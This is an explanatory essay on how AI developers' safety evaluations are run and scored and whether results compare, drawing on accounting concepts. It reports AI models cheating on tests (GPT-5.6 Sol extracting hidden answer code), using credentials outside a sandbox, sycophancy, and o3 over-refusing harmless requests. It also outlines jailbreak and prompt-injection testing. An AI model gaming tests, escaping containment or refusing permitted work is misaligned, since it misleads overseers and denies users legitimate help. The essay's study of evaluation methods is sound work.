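# Common or tailored methods in AI safety evaluation reports, and whether results can be compared

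## What safety evaluation reports contain and why readers compare them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities, behaves harmfully, or has safeguards that hold. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many of these evaluations before they release a model, and publish the results in a system card, which some call a model card or model report. Each developer chooses its own tasks, settings and scoring, and often changes them from one release to the next, so two results with the same name may not measure the same thing. Whether developers should instead use one fixed method depends largely on what readers want the results for.

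According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), developers publish the cards for two main reasons. The results give the public some evidence for the developers' safety claims, and they let outside experts check the methods, which are still immature.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a typical recent example. It covers a family of three models, the largest of which is Sol. Much of it concerns everyday behaviour, including whether the models produce forbidden content, invent facts, delete a user's files or go beyond their instructions. The most important part covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. For each of these areas, OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. In biology,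 a model is High if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, sorts its biological tests by which level they help assess. Anthropic has its own policy and levels.

### The main kinds of test

The simplest kind is the question benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. The GPT-5.6 card includes 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, written by virologists for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick every true statement and no false ones to earn credit. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning mark at 31%, about the level of the 80th-percentile expert, and Sol scored 55.5%. But Sol scored below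 the expert mark on another test of laboratory troubleshooting, with 43.5% against 54% on 108 open-ended questions about errors in published protocols. The best scores were above the mark on three of OpenAI's four such tests, and OpenAI treated the models as High as a precaution.

Agent tasks test what a model can do when it has a computer and tools and must reach a goal over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Sol on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. The institute cautioned that its test networks are smaller and simpler than real companies' networks.

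In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to make a system misbehave. They may write a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the model's training to refuse, or use prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Reports usually give the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which the testers got the system to comply, under a stated rule for counting attempts. For jailbreaks, OpenAI instead reports the defender's success rate. Both figures depend on how hard the attackers tried. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and few outside testers could match that.

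The remaining kind of evaluation uses human participants. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes uplift studies, in which one group works on a risky task with an AI model and a control group works with other resources, such as web search alone. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps. Some exercises rely on participants' own judgment instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of one in which participants worked on two research scenarios with its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These figures report participants' opinions about how they would have done without the model, which a control group would have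 measured.

The Forum, an industry body, also separates tests by their purpose. A maximal capability evaluation estimates the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, while a safeguard evaluation measures what a user can still get it to do afterwards. A product may still be safe if its model scores high on the first kind, but that is much less likely if it scores high on the second, so readers need to know which kind a published figure comes from.

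### From a task to a published figure

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into poorly defended servers. Its staff write 40 tasks, each with a simulated server that holds a secret string of characters. The model succeeds at a task if it breaks in and reads the string.

Evaluators must first decide which version of the system to test. A released product is often a model plus filters that block dangerous requests, and the same model may be released with different sets of filters. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model both as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. Filters can also make test results hard to interpret. When outsiders tried to test the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model, according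 to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so a score might reflect a mixture of two models. The invented developer wants to measure raw capability, so it switches its filters off.

A language model only produces text, so to attack a server it needs a harness, the software that gives it prompts, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, keeps its notes and lets it retry. A model that fails in a crude harness may succeed in a better one. The staff also set an inference budget, a limit on the computation the model may use on each task. They stop each run after one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because scores tend to change with the budget, OpenAI replaced many single scores in the GPT-5.6 card with curves that plot performance against the effort the model uses.

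Models can behave differently each time, so the staff allow five attempts per task, which makes 200 runs. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides which runs succeeded. Here, a program finds the correct secret string in 96 runs. A second model reads the logs and rejects 12 of these, leaving 84 successes. In the 12 rejected runs, the tested model had found the string through a fault in the test without breaking into anything.

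Such decisions can determine the result. METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often. METR's estimate depended so heavily on how it counted the cheating runs that it did not consider the figure a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

The invented developer can now publish a score, and it has several to choose from:

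| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 84 of 200 runs | 42% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 26 of 40 tasks | 65% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 9 of 40 tasks | 22.5% |

All three are correct. The middle row best reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep retrying. If defenders would notice repeated failures, success per attempt matters more, and OpenAI gives roughly this reason for scoring one of its hacking tests that way. The gap is just as wide in practice. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (64%) and that its average success rate on the same set was 28%.

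A test's protocol is everything that determines how testers run and score it: the system version, tasks, harness, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. A headline usually gives only the score.

### Who uses the figures, and for what

Developers are the first to use their own evaluation results, when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI wrote that the evaluations are "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", in a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from research to use by employees and then by outside customers. In September 2026 the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety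 systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI was judging one model against a standard, so a rival's score would not have helped it decide.

But such a judgement needs a clear standard, and developers do not always state one. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 somewhat more capable in biology than its predecessors but below the next risk level, without making clear what score would have reached that level. Anthropic often reasons by comparison with its earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a similar argument about biological weapons. This reasoning holds only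 if both models were given equivalent tests. A release decision can therefore depend on comparing models from a single company, which can keep the results comparable by not changing its method.

A regulator deciding whether a model requires stronger safeguards has to know whether the model exceeds a threshold, while one deciding which of six developers to inspect first has to rank them. Few regulators now have the power to make either decision. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that no law yet requires outside evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers.

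Businesses that choose between models need comparisons across developers. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation* (2026) lists the system card for each model that Ask Sage, a reseller, can supply. Developers publish comparisons with their competitors on capability and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Safety results are harder to compare. A law firm might want to know which assistant is less likely to obey instructions hidden in a document. The GPT-5.6 card has a table on hidden instructions, in which the score for search and function-calling attacks rises from 0.697 for GPT-5.4 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the table includes only OpenAI's models. The firm would also want to know how the assistant behaves with the firm's own files and software,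 which no ranking of models can show.

Researchers who follow the progress of AI need to compare results both across companies and over the years. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the campaign group's assessment of developers, sets out what each company tested and how. Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its graders, data and policies change, and that readers should generally not compare scores in older cards directly with its latest results on forbidden content. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, would like every laboratory to run every test that any laboratory runs, partly to make results comparable. He proposed this in *GPT 5.5*, his review of an earlier OpenAI card.

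Journalists need comparisons to make figures meaningful to their readers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most people would learn very little from the 3.1% alone, but next to 39% it looks like a large improvement, and it probably is one if Anthropic ran the same scenarios in the same way each time. To add an OpenAI model to that ranking, someone would have to run Anthropic's test on it.

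### Four possible answers

Should developers, then, report by a common methodology? There are four main answers.

If every developer used one fixed method, they would all run the same tasks in the same harness, with the same budget, number of attempts and judge. Buyers and researchers could then compare the results. But a fixed test may suit some systems badly, and it becomes outdated as models improve. OpenAI replaced its older hacking challenges because its models could already solve most of them.

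Under free choice with full disclosure, developers would choose their own methods but would have to describe each protocol in enough detail for an expert to judge the result. They could then fit their tests to the system and the risk. But readers would have to compare the results themselves, and they could not always repeat a test from its description. Some headline results in one Anthropic system card depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or configurations closed to the public, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

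A regulator could also approve a short list of methods and let each developer pick one, as the United States securities regulator did for companies' reporting of market risk in 1997. Readers would need to learn only a few methods, but they still could not easily compare developers that picked different ones.

The last answer is a common core with tailored additions. All developers would run a small shared set of tests under a fixed protocol, and each would add tests for its own system, users and safeguards. How well this worked would depend largely on what the core included and who kept it up to date.

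Financial risk reporting is a reasonable place to look for experience, because banks and listed companies also publish estimates of harm that has not yet happened, often from their own models, which outsiders cannot rerun. Their regulators have faced the choice between common and tailored methods for decades and have tried several approaches.

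## Comparability, consistency and uniformity

Two boards write most of the world's rules for company accounts. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets international standards, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets those of the United States. Each has published a framework that explains the ideas behind its rules, including what makes two companies' figures comparable. That explanation applies to AI safety evaluations with little change.

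### What accountants mean by the three words

Investors have to choose, for example, which company to put money into, so a figure is more useful to them if they can compare it with a similar figure for another company, or for the same company a year earlier. The IASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* starts from this point and defines comparability as the quality that lets readers identify and understand similarities and differences between items. Comparability therefore always involves at least two items. Two safety results are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the systems, not the methods.

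Consistency is the use of the same method, either by one reporter over time or by several reporters at once. The IASB treats comparability as the goal and consistency as something that helps to reach it.

Uniformity requires everyone to use the same method, whatever their circumstances. The IASB distinguishes this from comparability, because "like things must look alike and different things must look different". FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) contains the same wording.

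Suppose two delivery firms each buy a van for £40,000. One firm drives its van day and night and wears it out in four years, while the other firm's van lasts ten. If a uniform rule made every company spread the cost of a van over five years, both firms would report a cost of £8,000 a year, and investors would see no difference. If each firm instead spread the cost over the van's expected life, they would report £10,000 and £4,000, which is closer to their true costs. But each firm would then have to estimate how long its van will last, and a firm that wants to look profitable can overestimate.

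The boards do not favour free choice either. They accept that the same thing can be faithfully represented in several ways, but hold that allowing alternative methods makes figures less comparable. They also rank comparability below relevance and faithful representation. A figure must first be relevant to the reader's decision and faithfully represent what it claims to represent, and comparability cannot make up for the lack of either. A test with no bearing on any real danger would produce useless results, even if every developer ran it in the same way and the results were consistent.

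The boards also accept that a better method may justify a temporary loss of comparability, and that disclosure can partly make up for it. METR accepted such a loss in January 2026, when it revised how it estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human experts' working time, that it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, removed or revised many of the old ones, and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Although neither model had changed, the ratio between their horizons rose from about 16 to about 59. Some of that movement was random noise. METR also acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated", but judged that the better tasks justified it. Dividing GPT-5's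 new figure by GPT-4's old one gives about 25, which is not the right ratio under either method.

### How reproducibility differs

A result is reproducible if another tester, following the same protocol on the same system, gets roughly the same result. The closest idea in the accounting frameworks is verifiability, which means that independent, knowledgeable observers could agree that a figure is a faithful representation. One way to verify a figure is to recalculate it from the same inputs by the same method.

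Reproducibility concerns one result and comparability concerns two, and either is possible without the other. Two developers might publish scores that anyone can reproduce exactly, but the scores would not be comparable if one developer allowed a single attempt per task and the other allowed a hundred. Or a developer might test two models side by side under suitable conditions and then withdraw one of them. Nobody could repeat the test, but the comparison would still be sound. Such withdrawals are a practical problem for anyone who wants a long record of results. METR had published time horizons for 33 models using its old method but re-estimated only 14, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

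A reproducible result can still be wrong. If a fault in a test inflates the score, everyone who repeats the test will get the same inflated score.

### When readers can compare attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, applies similar reasoning to red-teaming. It draws on the social sciences, which have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy.

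If testers get one system to comply with 65% of harmful requests and another with 40%, readers want to know which system would resist attackers better in use. But the testers tried only a sample of requests, much as a pollster asks a thousand people how they will vote in order to learn about millions. The quantity in the world that a score is meant to estimate is called the estimand. To define it for an attack success rate, testers have to state which harmful requests matter, how common each one is, what counts as success, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed.

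Chouldechova and colleagues then present two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Their example of a comparison that lacks it is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on an old one. More patients might die in three years than in two even if the drugs were equally good, and a larger trial would not fix the problem. The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each score is a good estimate of its estimand. They also hold that conceptual coherence is necessary, so a comparison without it fails however accurate the scores are.

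Many reports now include confidence intervals, which show how much a score might have moved if the testers had drawn a different sample. They do not show whether two testers were measuring different things, or whether a test gives scores that are always too high.

A comparison can lack conceptual coherence even when both results come from the same system card. Suppose a card reports that a model complied with 5% of harmful requests about weapons and 20% of those about fraud. The fraud requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful, so the gap does not show that the model is weaker on fraud. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The two rates would be comparable if the testers had drawn both sets of requests from what real users ask, because the rates would then estimate how often the model complies with each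 kind in practice.

The same paper contains two examples showing that an identical procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. In one, a company runs the same benchmark on an old and a new version of its system, unaware that its staff included the benchmark's questions in the new version's training data. The new score therefore no longer measures the same ability. In the other, testers want to know how much toxic speech a system produces in English and in French in Canada. They need one definition of toxic speech for both languages but different test material for each. The definition of what the testers are measuring has to stay the same, and applying it consistently sometimes requires changing the procedure.

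### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

The number of attempts per request is part of the definition of what a test measures. For example, two systems might receive the same harmful requests. System A has a 2% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. System B always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the rest. The score is the share of requests with which a system complied at least once.

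With one attempt per request, System A scores 2% and System B scores 10%, so A looks five times safer. Repeated attempts leave B's score at 10% but raise A's. If the attempts are independent, the chance that A refuses a request all *n* times is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
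| 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The ranking reverses at the sixth attempt, and by the hundredth System A looks almost nine times worse. A is probably safer if the provider suspends an account after three refused requests. B is probably safer if attackers can retry freely, unless its 10% includes the most dangerous requests.

A reader also cannot convert one kind of score into the other. A system that complied with every request 10% of the time would have the same single-attempt score as System B, but over a hundred attempts at each request it would comply with almost all of them at least once. A reader would need the results for each request to tell the two systems apart, and headline figures do not include these.

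Real models fall between the two systems. In the capability tests reported in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help it only on the tasks with mixed results.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in published work by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival's, and concluded that theirs was more effective. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but these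 two figures are not enough to show that.

They also tested two older open models, collecting 49 responses to each request under each of many settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses varied much more, and was highest under settings that gave many requests a small chance of success. So even for one model, one score can change while the other stays nearly the same. The researchers had to run these tests because existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate the scores. The papers they reviewed often defined the success rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out the calculation.

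### How an identical judge can mislead

Two developers might use the same requests, number of attempts and other settings, and the same judge to decide which responses count as successes. Their scores can still be misleading, because a judge can make different mistakes on different systems.

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. If *a* is the true success rate, the score that testers should expect is:

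expected score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The term with TPR covers the real successes that the judge catches, and the term with FPR covers the failures that it mistakes for successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected scores are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. For those scores to arise, the judge must have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system, called System C here, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, System D. With 1,000 responses from each, the count looks like this:

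| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 380 | 450 |
| Real failures that the judge counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Total successes, according to the judge | 460 | 600 |
| Responses that the judge gets right | 800 | 800 |

System D appears to be 14 percentage points worse than System C, but the whole difference comes from the judge, which misses more of C's real successes and raises more false alarms about D. A report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy, 80% for both systems, would hide these errors.

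If the judge made mistakes at the same rates on both systems, the gap between their scores would equal the true gap multiplied by TPR minus FPR. With System C's rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6 points. Readers would underestimate the difference but, apart from sampling noise, would still rank the two systems correctly.

Some evidence suggests that judges treat systems differently. In figures from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge put the success rate of one attack at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so at least one judge ranked the two models wrongly. The same researchers noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Both examples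 involve old models and judges, but a model's style of answering can mislead newer judges too.

Testers can correct for such errors if they know the rates. People check a sample of each system's responses by hand, estimate the TPR and FPR for that system, and solve the formula for *a*:

*a* = (score − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for System C and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for System D. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's performance separately for each system and apply a statistical correction where the differences are large. The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample that people checked, and a small sample would leave a wide margin of error.

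The correction also requires the people who check the sample to agree on what counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's policy on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and clearly be allowed in two. A judge that detected compliance perfectly would still have produced a misleading score from these requests, because complying with some of them was not a violation.

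### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a hard case for these ideas because it produced three very different figures from one set of tasks run on one model.

To estimate a time horizon, METR normally runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The time horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also searches the runs for cheating, with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

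METR calculated the time horizon under three treatments of the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three figures estimate different quantities. The 11.3-hour figure reflects the tasks that Sol completes within the rules, given its tendency to break them. This is close to what an employer would want to know, since faked work is no use. For someone who wants to know what Sol could do if it tried honestly, 11.3 hours is too low, because Sol may have cheated on some tasks that it was able to solve. The figure of over 270 hours counts passes obtained by any means, so it partly measures how easy the tests were to cheat. The 71-hour figure lies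 between the other two, but it leaves out the cheating runs, so METR had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

Comparing Sol's time horizon with another model's requires the same rule for cheating on both sides. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the natural choice for Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* used that figure when it placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, was about 13 hours at first and about 6 hours once METR had excluded the successes that came from cheating. Sol's time horizon is a little under twice GPT-5.4's if cheating is excluded for both models, and more than 20 times as long if cheating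 is counted as success for both. Comparing Sol's highest figure with GPT-5.4's lower one would mix the two rules and make Sol's time horizon seem more than 45 times as long.

Applying the same rule to every model makes the comparison coherent, but not necessarily valid. The standard rule counts each run in which a model cheated as a failure, whether or not the model could have solved the task. This barely lowers the score of a model that seldom cheats, but it may lower Sol's a great deal. As with the judge, one rule produces larger errors for one system than for another. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between models may come from the test. Repairing the faults and rerunning the affected tasks would probably give a better estimate of what Sol can do than any of the three ways of counting.

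In January, METR (2026) warned that error bars on time horizons were typically a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. They are slightly narrower for comparisons between models, because models' results on the tasks tend to be correlated. An estimate for Sol that is slightly under twice the one for GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence of a large improvement. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, including both of the higher figures for Sol.

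METR concluded, without relying on any of the three figures, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR did not need a time horizon it trusted to judge Sol against a threshold, but readers have no sound figure for ranking Sol precisely against its rivals.

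## How methods differ between developers' current reports

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which all three leading developers have reported results, shows how much a test's settings can vary between releases and between developers. Models must fix real faults in existing software, and automated checks decide whether each repair works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that people checked the tasks for quality. The test also had a safety use, because the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of OpenAI's Medium risk level for model autonomy at the time.

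### One coding test under many settings

The developers' main settings are below. A trial is one run of the whole test, and reasoning is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

| Models | Tasks | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4, average of 5 trials |
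| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tools and a tool for submitting answers, average of 10 trials |

The number of trials matters least, because it affects how noisy an average is but not what it estimates. Suppose a model always solves 300 of 500 tasks, never solves another 100, and solves each of the remaining 100 half the time. Its average score will be 70%, and the score from a single trial will typically differ from that by about one percentage point. Averaging over five trials reduces the typical error to about 0.45 points, and averaging over 25 reduces it to 0.2.

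Leaving out tasks can matter more. If a model solves 70% of OpenAI's 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve. Leading models are often only a point or two apart, so the missing tasks could change their ranking.

Differences in tools and reasoning can change results the most, because a model allowed to plan and think before it edits a file is effectively a different system from one that isn't. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 put several models' scores in one table, but only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from matching setups.

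On some tests, the score depends on how many times the model answers each question. OpenAI once scored its models on AIME, a mathematics competition, by taking the most common of many answers to each question. It used 64 answers for o1 and eight for o3, and using more answers tends to raise the score. For GPT-5, it seems to have stopped using this method and added tools, and it warns readers in a footnote not to compare scores achieved with tools to those achieved without them.

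OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, partly because some models had seen its problems in training.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

Safety tests have more settings to vary than coding tests because they also involve an attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much these settings affect prompt injection results. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical screen with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic published all of these figures, but a less careful developer could have truthfully reported only one of them, from 0% to 78.6%.

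Results also depend on whether attackers can adapt their methods. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that attackers who adapted to the model in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far safer than the 56% figure suggests.

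Fable 5's score can be compared with the 0% that Opus 4.6 scored in its coding environment only if the attackers and tasks were equally difficult. Attackers who revise each attempt after seeing the last one fail are usually harder to resist than attackers who repeat a fixed list, so Fable 5's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it is more vulnerable.

An outside test makes some comparisons easier. The security company Gray Swan worked with UK AISI to test several models on 19 scenarios from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results, reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6.

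The table sets these results beside OpenAI's own scores for resistance to hidden instructions, where higher is better.

| Results | Known differences in method | Can readers compare them? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 using a computer, 200 attempts: 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | None apart from the safeguards | Yes. The gap estimates how much the safeguards help |
| ART, one attempt: Opus 4.6 about 18%, Mythos Preview 0.1% | None in the scenarios or number of attempts | Yes, if the models had similar settings |
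| OpenAI's test: GPT-5.4 0.697, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.910 | None shown within the table | Yes, if OpenAI used the same attacks and grader for both |
| Opus 4.6 using a computer: 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 | Number of attempts | Only to see how much persistence helps an attacker |
| GPT-5.6 Sol 0.910, Opus 4.6 17.8% | Tasks, tools, attacks and scoring | No |

Sol's score of 0.910 and Opus 4.6's score measure different things. Subtracting 0.910 from one and calling the result a 9% attack success rate would put both scores on the same scale, but it would not justify concluding that Sol is about twice as safe as Opus 4.6.

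### Refusals with and without the product's safeguards

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests also differ in how much of the product they include. A developer can test the model through its programming interface (API) with only the user's request, add the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), or test the finished product with its filters.

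Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai, its consumer website, than through the API without a system prompt. This held for both single requests and longer conversations. A business that builds its own product on the API would therefore learn little from the website's results.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Of the models tested, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A rival that tested its finished product with filters on could report better results even if its underlying model were worse.

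### The same virology test in two formats

Biology offers a three-way comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported versions of SecureBio's virology test in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues compared what the three reports contained:

| Report | What earned credit | Labelled confidence intervals | Human experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Choosing the one correct answer | No | Yes |
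| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Choosing every correct answer | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Choosing the one correct answer | Yes | No |

The test format affected whether o3 showed progress over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported 59% for both models in the easier format. When SecureBio later tested them in the harder format, where they had to choose every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been close to the highest score that the easier format allowed.

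OpenAI had moved to the harder format by the time of GPT-5.6, so comparing Sol's 55.5% with o3's published 59% would make it seem that OpenAI's models had become worse at virology. SecureBio's 44% for o3 is a much better basis for comparison, although different testers produced the two results and the question sets may differ slightly.

In the 2025 reports, the most comparable results from different developers are those for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since both models took an early version of the test in the easier format. Opus 4's result is closer in format to SecureBio's later tests of o3. Neither comparison is reliable, because none of the three developers fully described its elicitation, meaning how it tried to get the model's best performance.

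Comparisons with people have the same weakness. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results to make them easier to interpret, but the virologists took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. The comparison therefore overstates how well Gemini did relative to the virologists.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

A single team can avoid such mismatches by testing several developers' models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on both companies' public models, and they published their results on 27 August. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies used public APIs and relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

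Anthropic's results come from Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Their largest test used a version of Claude as an automated auditor. Starting from about 250 written instructions, it invented situations, played users, and held roughly 1,250 long conversations with each model. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model was being tested.

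No model was severely misaligned in these tests. o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or praise for them. But o3 refused harmless requests more often, scoring high for over-refusal in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

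OpenAI (2025) concentrated on four areas. The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 in tests of whether a model follows its system prompt when a user tries to override it, but they generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini in jailbreak tests.

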